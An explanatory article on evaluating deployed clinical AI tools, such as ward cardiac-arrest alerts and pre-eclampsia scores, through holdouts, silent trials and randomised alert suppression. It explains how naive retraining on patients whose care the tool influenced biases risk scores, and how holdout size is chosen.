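# Preserving unexposed comparison groups when evaluating deployed clinical AI tools

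## Why deployment erases the comparison, and what an unexposed group restores

Clinical AI tools turn patient data into something staff can act on, such as a risk score, an alert or a draft note. Hospitals that use one want to know whether patients do better because of it. They also periodically need to retrain its model on recent records, since patients and treatments change. Both tasks require information about care that the tool has not influenced. An unexposed comparison group is a set of patients, clinicians or sites whose care the tool does not influence, and a holdout is one that a hospital deliberately keeps after deploying the tool.

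*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a trial at four South Korean hospitals, describes VUNO Med-DeepCARS, an alert for deteriorating patients on general wards. The software uses heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure and temperature to compute a score between 0 and 100 for the likelihood of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. It updates the score whenever staff enter new measurements, and clinicians see the result in the electronic record alongside the vital signs. When the score crosses a threshold, the software issues an alert. The hospital's rapid response team then reviews the patient, and the ward's clinicians are advised to reassess care. Staff may order blood tests, give oxygen or fluids, recommend a move to intensive care, or leave the treatment unchanged.

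A clinical AI tool can benefit patients only through what staff decide to do. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI as an intervention* that evaluators should assess these tools as they would a treatment, by asking how outcomes change when clinicians have them. A model can predict cardiac arrest very accurately and still fail to improve outcomes if staff already knew which patients were in danger or had nothing useful to offer them.

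### The missing counterfactual

Each patient on the ward has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the alert in use and Y(0) without it. Each equals 1 if the patient has a cardiac arrest and 0 if not. The tool's average effect is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). The hospital observes only one of the two outcomes for each patient; the other is the counterfactual. This is true of every treatment, and the usual remedy is to estimate the mean of Y(0) from similar patients who went without, but there are no such patients once every ward has the alert.

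Last year's patients are an imperfect substitute for an unexposed group because mortality also changes over time for reasons unrelated to the tool (a secular trend). Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied three English hospital trusts that had introduced screening tools for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The unadjusted odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the tools were introduced. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, admission patterns and the mix of patients, a clear overall reduction remained at only one trust.

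Patients whose alerts nobody acted on are a worse substitute for an unexposed group. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial of a ward alert, 2,906 patients triggered an alert. The investigators put the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours in one group and labelled the rest "usual care". Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second, or roughly 15 patients against 31. The alert had fired for everyone in both groups, and the groups differed in how staff responded. Clinicians may not have acted on alerts for patients to whom they had little left to offer, and some patients may have arrested before anyone could respond. The investigators adjusted for potential confounders, but adjustment can deal only with differences that the hospital recorded. *Holdout sets for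 safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly that patients who received a score and then went untreated do not make a holdout, so the hospital has to create one deliberately.

### How a successful alert spoils its own records

Suppose the alert flags 1,000 patients, each with a 20% risk of deteriorating under usual care, so 200 would deteriorate. Staff respond to every alert with a treatment that halves the risk, and 100 patients deteriorate instead. The alert has prevented 100 patients from deteriorating, and the hospital's records now show a 10% deterioration rate among high-scoring patients.

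An analyst who compares the 20% forecast with the 10% outcome may well conclude that the model overestimates risk. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it will predict a 10% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold is 15%, the new model does not trigger an alert for the next 1,000 similar patients, staff do not treat them early, and 200 deteriorate. Retraining on the records of these 1,000 patients raises the predicted risk to 20% again and restores the alerts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, list this kind of oscillation among the known risks of repeated retraining.

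A prediction has a performative effect when it prompts actions that change the outcome it predicts. Naive updating means retraining a model on patients whose care it has already influenced, without correcting for that influence. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, gave the problem its popular name.

Correcting the records for treatment afterwards is difficult. If staff treat only a share *a* of the flagged patients, chosen without regard to their risk, the observed rate is 20% × (1 − 0.5*a*), which is 15% when they treat half. An analyst who knows *a* and how much the treatment lowers risk can work back to 20%. In practice, staff choose whom to treat partly by how ill patients look, and they may respond with a telephone call or closer monitoring that never enters the record. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that the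 records may not show that anyone intervened at all.

Performative effects can also make a bad model look good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies, as predicted. After retraining on such deaths, the model gives the next patient no chance of survival. The model remains accurate because acting on its prediction harmed the patient, whereas accuracy fell in the ward example because acting on the prediction helped. Monitoring accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases from each other or from an ordinary change in the patients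 being admitted.

Suppose the hospital now hides the alert for 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients, chosen at random. On average, 40 of the 200 (20%) will deteriorate, compared with 80 of the other 800 (10%). The hospital can then estimate both the original risk and the size of the benefit, although a single group of 200 could easily show any rate between about 14% and 26% by chance. Hiding the alerts also means that about 20 patients will deteriorate who would have stayed well if staff had seen their alerts.

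### When the alert changes what staff count

A tool can also change the records without changing anyone's health. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients in a year and its coders label 500 of them as having sepsis, of whom 100 die. A sepsis alert then prompts staff to record the diagnosis more often. This adds 250 milder cases that would previously have been coded as pneumonia or a urinary infection. Five of these patients die, as they would have without the alert.

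| Invented figures | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients coded as having sepsis | 500 | 750 |
| Deaths among those patients | 100 | 105 |
| Deaths per coded case | 20% | 14% |
| Deaths from all causes | 300 | 300 |
| Deaths per admission | 3% | 3% |

Suppose sepsis mortality falls from 20% to 14% after a hospital deploys an alert, but the alert has saved nobody. The rate could fall because the alert leads clinicians to diagnose more mild cases, which increases the number of sepsis patients without changing the number of deaths. Comparing deaths per admission with those in an unexposed group over the same months would show no gain.

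Honeyford and colleagues found a similar pattern in the English trusts. When a screening tool was introduced, recorded sepsis rose and so did the number of deaths among patients coded with sepsis, but the proportion of those patients who died fell. They note that digital tools often automate sepsis coding from clinicians' responses. Their main analysis therefore counted deaths among all patients with a bacterial infection serious enough to cause sepsis, a broader group that depends less on who receives the sepsis label. Bias can also distort the result in the opposite direction. If early treatment stops infections from turning into sepsis, the remaining cases are the more severe ones, and mortality per case rises.

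Changes in national rules have similar effects. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports*, an analysis of more than a million English hospital episodes, found that admissions with sepsis as the primary diagnosis increased, and the mix of patients changed, after new coding guidance in April 2017. An unexposed group accounts for this because the guidance reaches both groups at once, but it does not account for changes in coding caused by the tool itself. If evaluators in the invented hospital compared deaths per *coded case*, they would find 14% in exposed wards and 20% in unexposed wards and report a benefit, even if they had randomised carefully.

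An unexposed group therefore helps only if staff record outcomes in the same way in both groups, through a process the tool does not influence. Randomisation cannot ensure this. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point that randomisation establishes what caused a measured difference, but not whether the measure represents the benefit claimed.

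A similar problem affects the ward alert trial that Kim and colleagues describe, whose main outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward. Their protocol lists recommending a transfer to intensive care or a do-not-resuscitate order among the possible responses to an alert. Either could reduce the number of ward arrests without preventing a death, because the arrest would happen in another unit or staff would not attempt resuscitation. In-hospital death from any cause, a secondary outcome in the trial, is harder to change in this way.

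### Silent mode

Before deploying a tool, a hospital can run it in silent mode, in which it processes live patients' data and stores the outputs without showing them to clinicians. A study run this way is a silent trial, which McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also call a silent evaluation or shadow trial in *Artificial intelligence in context*. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they have no performative effect. If the model is right, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the predicted outcome.

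Silent trials find faults that tests on old data miss. Joshi and colleagues cite a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants; the model's performance deteriorated in a silent trial. The new patients differed in age and in the proportion of left to right kidneys, and the data format had changed. A hospital can also learn how many alerts a day to expect. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, stress that a silent trial can show whether the data arrive in time for a prediction to be useful. They cite *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which found 75 silent evaluations across 16 countries and notes that no formal guidelines exist for conducting them.

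Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a silent trial cannot show whether the tool helps patients. Every patient is unexposed during the trial and exposed once the tool goes live, so the hospital never has both groups at the same time, as the comparison requires. It can have both by keeping the tool silent for some patients after it goes live for the rest.

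Stored scores also identify the patients who would have triggered an alert. In the non-randomised ward trial, only about 8% of 35,627 admissions triggered an alert or would have. If the alert lowers risk by one percentage point among flagged patients and does nothing for the others, the difference across all admissions is 0.08 points, which is very hard to detect. Comparing only the flagged patients in each group avoids this dilution.

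### Three ways to keep a group unexposed

The unit of randomisation is the patient, clinician, ward, clinic or hospital assigned to have the tool or go without it. Patients assigned together, such as everyone on one ward, form a cluster. The choice of unit matters largely because of contamination, which occurs when the tool changes the care of patients meant to be unexposed. For example, a nurse who has answered many alerts may start to notice the same warning signs in patients whose alerts are hidden. Contamination can also occur through staffing, since extra attention for a flagged patient may leave less for other patients nearby. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration alert whose risk information nurses used when assigning patients.

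Alert suppression randomizes individual patients. The tool scores everyone, and when a patient's score crosses the threshold, the alert is randomly either shown to staff or only stored. The two groups then differ only by chance, but the same staff usually care for both.

In a stepped-wedge rollout, sites start using the tool at different times, in random order, until all have it. The four hospitals in the trial of the ward alert switched over one after another during one year, with a seven-day transition at each. Sites still waiting serve as the unexposed group, which shrinks at every step and is gone by the end. Because exposure increases over time, analysts have to separate the tool's effect from changes that would have happened over time anyway.

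A hospital system can instead withhold the tool entirely from some clinicians, wards or hospitals while others use it. Separating the groups this way reduces contamination, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare, and a handful of hospitals can differ in many ways even after random assignment.

In all three designs, unexposed patients still receive ordinary care. In the South Korean trial, the comparison group has conventional early warning scores and the same rapid response teams, so the trial estimates what the AI tool adds to them.

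### Two uses of a holdout

In the example of 1,000 flagged patients, evaluators need the gap between 20% and 10%, which measures the tool's effect. The 20% from the holdout is also useful to developers, because a model retrained on the held-out records learns the risk patients face when nobody has acted on a score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue for holdouts mainly as a source of clean data for retraining, but note that a randomly chosen holdout can also be used for evaluation.

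Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate how a holdout could be used for retraining with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin prevents some of the cases that the score predicted. Women in the holdout would have no score calculated at their first scan and would receive the best care available without one. Developers would fit the next version of the score only to these women's records. Some of the women may still take aspirin because a doctor was worried for other reasons, so the records are "clean" only of the score's influence. They show the risk under usual care, which can be lower than the risk with no treatment at all.

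A holdout designed to measure a tool's effect may be poorly suited to retraining it, and vice versa. To measure an effect, evaluators need two comparable groups with enough events in each, and they can restrict the study to flagged patients. Retraining requires no exposed group, but it does require records from the whole range of patients the model will score, including those at low risk. If staff see only alerts, the records of unflagged patients are already nearly unaffected by the tool. Developers can combine these with the records of flagged patients whose alerts were hidden, counting each held-out patient five times if the hospital hid one alert in five. If staff see every score, as with the South Korean product, a low score may reassure them and change care too, so the hospital has to hide the scores of a random sample of all patients.

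## Theory: what a holdout buys and how large it should be

Lenert and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a model appears to degrade faster when it and the treatments it prompts are more effective. They doubted that refitting was always the best response and recommended building the treatments into the model. Developers often plan just to refit. Later work examines what happens to a score when it is refitted repeatedly, and how many patients a hospital would have to hold out to make refitting safe.

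### What repeated retraining does to a score

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) divide time into epochs. In epoch 0, clinicians give usual care without a score, and developers fit the first score to the outcomes. In every later epoch, clinicians act on the current score. Under naive updating, developers then replace that score with a new one fitted only to that epoch's patients. To isolate the effect of updating, the main analysis assumes that developers fit each score perfectly and that neither the patient population nor the clinicians' habits change.

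Each score then depends only on the one before it. If ρ is the current score for a certain kind of patient, the next score is h(ρ), the risk that remains after clinicians respond to ρ. A higher score prompts more treatment, which lowers the risk, so h slopes downwards.

Suppose a patient's risk is 50% under usual care, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point. The first score is 50%, so the actual risk falls to 25%. Developers refit the model and obtain a score of 25%, which prompts less treatment, so the risk rises to 37.5%. The next scores are 37.5%, about 31% and about 34%, and they eventually settle at 33.3%. If clinicians respond twice as strongly, the scores alternate between 50% and 0% indefinitely. Liley and colleagues prove that successive scores converge when the response is weak enough. The scores end up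 alternating between two values when h, the function that maps each score to the next, has a slope of −1 or steeper at the one score that maps to itself.

Convergence offers little reassurance. Once the score settles at 33.3%, a patient whose risk under usual care is 50% receives the treatment suited to a risk of 33.3%. That patient's risk is now 33.3%, up from 25% when the first score guided treatment. An audit comparing predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, because a third of these patients do have the outcome, as predicted. Liley and colleagues give a counterexample showing that a settled score need not produce the fewest adverse outcomes for a given amount of treatment.

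Better statistical methods do not solve the problem either. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the fitting procedure improves from one epoch to the next while the score's observed performance gets worse. Managers who saw those results might reject the better model. Naive updating is safe when nobody acts on the score, for example when surgeons use it only to tell patients their prognosis.

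Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the possible damage using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems, as HealthDay reported in *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). After retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% specificity, so it wrongly flagged more of the patients who would survive.

### Risk with and without the score

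Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues base their argument on two probabilities of the adverse outcome for a patient with characteristics x. The first, *f*(x), applies when clinicians have no score, and the second, *g*(x; ρ), applies when they use the score ρ. Developers want to estimate *f* so that clinicians know the patient's risk if they do nothing beyond standard practice. Once the score is in general use, the records contain only outcomes produced by *g*.

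A deliberately exaggerated example from the paper shows that naive updating can leave patients worse off than having no score. Certain pregnant women have a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under usual care, in which doctors already prescribe aspirin to some of them. A score flags these women, nearly all take aspirin, and their risk falls to 2%. Developers then refit the score, which now predicts a 2% risk for such women. Reassured by the low score, doctors no longer prescribe aspirin even to those who would have received it under usual care, and the risk rises to perhaps 70%.

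Knowing *g* is not enough to determine *f*. Suppose 15% of the patients with a score of 30% have the outcome. Their risk without the score may have been 30%, with treatment halving it, 20%, with treatment removing a quarter, or 15%, with treatment having no effect. The records are compatible with all three. The paper's assumptions add one equation, which links the score's accuracy to the number of cases it prevents, averaged over all patients. But one equation about an average cannot determine the risk of every kind of patient, and the supplement constructs other versions of *f* that also satisfy the equation.

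The original training data show what *f* was before deployment. But developers update a score because *f* has since changed, and they cannot predict the change.

### Four ways to maintain a score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare three practical strategies with an imaginary ideal, the oracle. They judge each strategy by its excess cases, meaning adverse outcomes beyond those that would occur if clinicians had a perfect estimate of *f*. N is the number of patients per unit of time.

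| Strategy | Records to which developers fit the score | Growth of excess cases with N |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Patients from before deployment | At least in proportion to N |
| Naive update | Recent patients whose care the score influenced | At least in proportion to N |
| Holdout | Recent patients for whom nobody calculated a score | As slowly as N^(2/3), if updates become more frequent as N grows |
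| Oracle | Recent outcomes as they would have been without a score, with nobody held out | The benchmark |

The results depend on several assumptions. Patients arrive at a steady rate, and the true risk *f* drifts gradually and unpredictably. When a score is newly fitted to n records, its error, the average squared difference from *f*, is proportional to 1/n. A perfect score would prevent some cases, and excess cases per patient rise in proportion to the score's error.

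Under these assumptions, the old score in the "no update" case drifts away from *f*, which exposes each patient to some average excess risk. The number of excess cases therefore doubles when the number of patients doubles.

The proof for naive updating considers two consecutive periods. An inaccurate score in the earlier period leads to excess cases in that period. If the score is accurate, clinicians use it to prevent many cases, so *g* lies well below *f*. Developers then fit the next score to *g*, and the excess cases occur in the later period. Either way, the cost per patient over the two periods cannot fall below a fixed amount, however many records the developers have, because more records only make their estimate of *g* more precise, and the score should estimate *f*.

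A holdout strategy leads to excess cases in three ways. Suppose developers update the score for a population of N patients u times a year and hold out n patients each time. The held-out patients lose the benefit of the score, which adds cases in proportion to u × n. Among everyone else, error from fitting the score to a limited number of records adds cases in proportion to N/n, and drift between updates adds cases in proportion to N/u. If n and u both grow as the cube root of N, all three terms grow as N^(2/3). For a population 1,000 times larger, developers would then hold out ten times as many patients per update and update ten times as often. Excess cases would rise 100-fold, compared with at least 1,000-fold under naive updating.

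The two-thirds power therefore depends on updating more often as the population grows. On a fixed schedule, such as every five years, the cost of drift between updates is again proportional to N, and excess cases under the holdout strategy also grow linearly. The best holdout size then grows as the square root of N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the holdout strategy's total cost approaches the oracle's as N increases, so the cost to held-out patients becomes negligible relative to the cost of drift. The other two strategies remain more expensive than the oracle by a fixed factor if updates are frequent enough.

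These results apply to large populations and do not show that a holdout is the best choice for one hospital over two years. Without drift, leaving the score unchanged is better than using a holdout, although naive updating is still harmful.

### How large the holdout should be

For a single update, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total expected cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

N is the total number of patients in the period, and n is the number held out. k₁ is the expected loss for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the expected loss for a patient whose clinician uses a score fitted to n records. Loss can be measured in cases, deaths or money.

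Holding out one more patient denies that patient the benefit of the score, which adds k₁ − k₂(n) to the total cost, but it also makes the score slightly more accurate for the other N − n patients. The total cost falls while the holdout is tiny, because an extra record noticeably improves the score for a great many people, and rises when the holdout is nearly the whole population, because hardly anyone is left to benefit. If additional records bring diminishing returns, there is exactly one minimum in between.

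The proof that there is a single best holdout size requires three further conditions. The cost per held-out patient must not depend on how many patients are held out, adding records must always improve the score, and a score fitted to very few records must be worse than usual care while one fitted to enough records is better. The best holdout is always larger than the number of records at which a new score first matches usual care.

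In a simple special case, losses are measured as the excess over those under a perfect score, and k₂(n) equals c/n for some constant c. The total loss is then smallest at n = √(cN/k₁). Quadrupling the number of patients doubles the best holdout size and halves its share of the population. The holdout should be smaller when patients lose more by going without the score.

### The pre-eclampsia calculation

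Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the formula to a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year. Developers refit the pre-eclampsia score every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk, whether or not they have the score. The cost is the number of pre-eclampsia cases.

To estimate k₁, the researchers used a study of 8,775 women, of whom 239 developed pre-eclampsia. They judged that doctors working from existing guidelines would place about 20% of the eventual cases in the top tenth by risk. That implies an untreated risk of about 5.4% in that tenth and 2.4% among the other women. They had no access to the original data behind the score, so they estimated k₂(n) from synthetic data designed to resemble it.

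They then looked for the minimum in two ways. The parametric method assumes that k₂(n) follows a power law, a·n^(−b) + c, and fits the three constants. The emulation method fits a more flexible curve to the total cost and repeatedly tests the holdout size that seems most likely to lower it. Flexibility matters because some complex models perform worse for a while as the data grow. In a simulation of this, the emulation method found both resulting low points in the cost, while the parametric method gave a size between them, far from the best one.

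The figures differ between Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' 2023 preprint and the version that the *Annals of Applied Statistics* accepted.

| | 2023 preprint | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ as printed | 0.0235, then 0.022 | 0.0235, then 0.02 |
| Best holdout, parametric method | 10,271 | 12,684 |
| 90% interval | 8,103 to 12,438 | 10,811 to 14,556 |
| Expected cases over five years | 8,172 | 8,177 |
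| Best holdout, emulation method | 13,313 | 13,313 |
| Expected cases over five years | 8,164 | 8,164 |

The accepted version recommends a holdout of around 12,000 pregnancies in its text, although its abstract still gives around 10,000. Both sizes give a similar expected number of cases, because that number changes little near its minimum. According to the emulation method, any size between 9,210 and 17,619 had more than a one-in-ten chance of keeping cases below 8,164. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a larger holdout when in doubt, since the expected number of cases can rise steeply if the holdout is too small.

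A holdout of 12,684 women is about 3% of the total. The researchers recommend placing it late in the five years so that the new score reflects current risks. Holding out a third of pregnancies during the last six months would be about enough. By the paper's figures, the risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% for held-out women and 2.034% for the others, or about 41 extra cases in the holdout.

Those two risks reproduce the total of 8,177 cases, so the calculation evidently used 0.0235 for k₁ and not the rounder value. But the accepted version retains an apparent error in how it arrives at 0.0235. Aspirin leaves about 63% of the untreated risk and removes 37%. To find the risk among treated women, the paper multiplies their untreated risk by 0.37 where it should multiply by 0.63. With 0.63, k₁ is about 2.5%. The same slip affects k₂(n), which becomes about 2.2% at the recommended size, and the five-year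 total rises to between 8,800 and 8,900 cases. (The paper also divides 8,177 by 5 million where it means 400,000, though the percentage it prints is right.)

The comparison also mixes two study populations. The estimate of k₁ comes from a study in which 2.7% of the women developed pre-eclampsia, whereas k₂(n) starts from a rate of about 2.4% in the data behind the original score. Most of the 0.32-point gap between held-out women and the others therefore comes from this difference in populations rather than from the benefit of the score. If both calculations started from the same rate, each held-out woman would lose less than the paper's figures imply, and the best holdout would be larger than 12,684. The aspirin error would then change the expected number of cases but not the best holdout size, because it scales the losses and gains equally. The example is more useful as a demonstration of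 the method than as a recommendation for a maternity service.

### Can causal modelling replace the holdout?

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) responded to Lenert and colleagues in a letter, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*. They agreed about the problem but argued that adding treatments to a model as variables is not enough to solve it. Clinicians deciding whether to treat need the "treatment-naive" risk, which is the patient's risk if nobody intervenes. Estimating it from ordinary records requires causal inference methods, which adjust for the reasons some patients received treatment and others did not. If the adjustment succeeds, developers can retrain on all patients' records and no patient has to go without the tool.

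An example in van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, shows why simpler corrections fail. A cardiovascular model from New Zealand includes a variable for blood pressure medication. For one 75-year-old woman who smokes, it predicts a five-year risk of 15% if she takes the medication and 11% if she does not. This is not a reason for her to stop, because people on the medication are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. Fitting the model only to people not taking the medication would again give about 11% for her, because those people tend to be healthier.

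Causal methods need a lot of data to do better. Van Geloven and colleagues list the required data as the times when patients start and stop treatment, and every factor that influences both the treatment decision and the outcome, including factors that change over time. Developers must also assume that no such factor is missing, which they cannot prove from the records. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the University of Michigan drew a related lesson from the critical care simulation, that hospitals need to track which patients the predictions have affected.

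Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that hospitals rarely have such records, because much of what clinicians do in response to a score goes unrecorded. Even a complete record of treatments would leave out what the doctor noticed at the bedside, which affects both the decision and the outcome. If doctors instead treated every patient above a threshold and none below it, the records would contain no untreated patients above the threshold from whom to estimate untreated risk. Randomising the treatment would solve this, but it would force some patients to take or forgo a drug, whereas a holdout leaves the decision to their doctor.

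The two camps also estimate different things. Causal modellers want the risk without treatment, while a holdout yields *f*, the risk under usual care without the score. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals already treated them intensively. A holdout would not correct this, since held-out patients with asthma would receive the same intensive treatment and survive. Clinicians can safely use *f* to decide who needs more than usual care. Withdrawing usual care because of a low score can be dangerous, because that decision requires the risk without that care, which a holdout cannot estimate.

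Causal modelling is therefore most promising where clinicians respond to a score with one well-recorded treatment, as with aspirin in pregnancy, and much less promising for a ward alert that may prompt a telephone call or a second look. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that other methods may cost less than a holdout where richer records exist, and suggest that data from exposed patients could supplement a holdout. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that purely predictive methods may give valid risk estimates under each treatment option only in randomised trials, though trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient.

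Developers who have neither a holdout nor adequate records must rely on workarounds. Some of the researchers who proposed holdouts faced this problem when they updated a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. They refitted the score naively, then gave each patient the higher of the old and new values. This protects against underestimating risk, but it overestimates the risk of any patient whose true risk has fallen, and the overestimates accumulate if the procedure is repeated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider it acceptable for a single update but untenable in the longer term. Developers could also prescribe exactly what clinicians must do at each score, so that the response is known, but this removes clinicians' discretion and can bring the score under medical device regulation.

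### Where the theory is weakest

The theorems assume that any error in the score does harm, but with many tools an error matters only if it changes a decision. If staff act only when a score crosses 15%, it makes no difference whether a patient scores 40% or 60%. In the pre-eclampsia example, doctors treat the top tenth, so only the ranking of the women matters. If everyone's risk rose by a fifth, an old score would be too low for every woman but would still select the right ones for aspirin. Keeping the old score can therefore do less harm than the theory suggests. Naive updating does not have this protection, because treatment lowers the recorded risk of the women at the top of the ranking, which can change the ranking itself.

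Holdouts are harder to use in small populations because they take up a larger share of the patients. Under the square-root rule, the holdout would be 12,684 of 400,000 pregnancies (about 3%), but about 1,270 of 4,000 (nearly a third). A single hospital would do better to pool its held-out records with those of other hospitals, provided their patients and usual care are similar.

Contamination is a problem for retraining too. If doctors apply what they have learned from the score to held-out patients, those patients' records no longer show what happens without the score's influence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not regard this as serious, because learning that lasts becomes part of usual care and the change in *f* is just more drift. That is reasonable for retraining unless doctors keep the skill only while they continue to see scores. In that case, a model fitted to the held-out records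 would underestimate the risk that patients face once the skill fades. The argument also doesn't help with measuring the tool's benefit, because learning shrinks the difference between the groups. The researchers suggest assigning some clinicians only held-out patients, but this design has its own difficulties.

The formula also requires a finite k₁. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without the score, k₁ is infinite and the best holdout is empty. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept this and conclude that clinicians in such settings must use a score that performs below its potential. They see a stronger case for holdouts where the outcome is not life-threatening and usual care already finds most cases, as with tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections. Most hospital alerts fall between these extremes. For these alerts, the formula can be used to estimate how many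 cases a holdout would cause and prevent, but it gives equal weight to a case in a held-out patient and a case prevented in a later patient, which is an ethical judgement.

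## Trials that suppress alerts at random for individual patients

Alert suppression builds a holdout one patient at a time, with the health record software deciding at random whose alerts to hide.

### How the software hides an alert

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this kind at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms, so staff often miss it. It shows up in blood tests as a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The alert used a fixed rule and no machine learning. A patient met the rule if creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest value in the previous seven days.

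Epic's record system checked the rule each time someone opened a patient's chart. The first time a patient met the rule, the software enrolled them and randomly assigned them to one of two groups. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician with authority to order treatment opened the chart. It offered to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of suggested tests. In the other group, the software logged a "silent" alert at the same moments without showing it. From this log, the investigators could tell which clinicians would have seen each hidden alert and how often. Over 22 months, the software logged 226,316 shown and silent alerts for 6,030 patients.

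Automatic enrolment is a large part of the design's appeal. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (Chen, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes THIRST, a trial at a London hospital in which doctors had to agree to each enrolment. A fixed-rule alert invited them to enter patients with suspected heart failure into a comparison of restricted and unrestricted fluid intake, and they enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients. THIRST did not test alert suppression, since doctors saw an alert in both groups telling them which treatment to give.

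Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions*, recommend using a random-number generator to assign patients to groups, rather than predictable shortcuts such as odd and even record numbers. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested Epic's sepsis alert by assigning patients according to the last digit of their internal identifier (Tarabichi, 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*). That digit is probably unrelated to how ill a patient is, and patients who return stay in the same group. But anyone who knows the rule can work out a patient's group in advance.

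Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, judged this shortcut inconsistently. They rated the MetroHealth trial at low risk of bias but marked down a Taiwanese trial for allocating patients by medical record number, which is much the same method.

### Comparing shown alerts with hidden ones

The main strength of alert suppression is that it compares patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one. In *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations*, Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues (2019) tested a system with 262 fixed rules, mostly about prescribing, in the internal medicine wards of Vimercate Hospital in Italy. One rule triggered a reminder to lower a drug's dose when a patient's kidneys were failing. The system generated reminders for all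 6,480 patients but displayed them for only half.

Doctors resolved the problem behind 38.0% of the displayed reminders. They also resolved 33.7% of the problems behind hidden reminders, which they had never seen. The system therefore accounted for only about four of the 38 percentage points. A hospital that logged only displayed reminders could easily have credited the system with all 38. (Moja and colleagues describe the effect as a change in practice for about 4 in 100 patients, but their percentages count reminders. Patients had more than four reminders each on average, and doctors resolved about 24 more per 100 patients when they could see them.)

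In the two groups combined, doctors resolved 25% of problems before the interim analysis and 39% afterwards. Researchers running a before-and-after study might have attributed this rise to the system, but the gap between the groups did not detectably change over the same period.

Analysts can safely restrict the comparison to a subgroup defined by data recorded before randomization. At MetroHealth, some patients had already received antibiotics when the sepsis alert fired, so it could not speed up their treatment. Among the 341 patients whose alert fired before they received antibiotics, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.7 hours when staff saw the alert and 3.6 hours when they did not.

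Restricting the comparison by anything that happens after randomization can bias it. Suppose 100 patients in each group trigger a first alert, and 50 of those whose alerts are hidden go on to trigger a second. In the visible-alert group, early treatment prevents a second alert in the 20 mildest of 50 similar patients, leaving the 30 sickest. An analyst who includes only patients with two alerts would compare these 30 with 50 patients of mixed severity in the hidden-alert group, and the tool may look harmful. The analysis should count outcomes from the first alert, shown or hidden, and include every patient who had one.

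Investigators also have to decide whether to randomise patients before or after the software scores them. In a trial of standard orders for chronic lung disease, Pletcher and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which newly admitted patients had the disease, and randomised only those who scored above a cut-off. Such a trial cannot show what happens to patients the model misses, or whether the tool affects patients it does not flag. Randomising everyone before scoring would include these patients, but it would dilute the measured effect.

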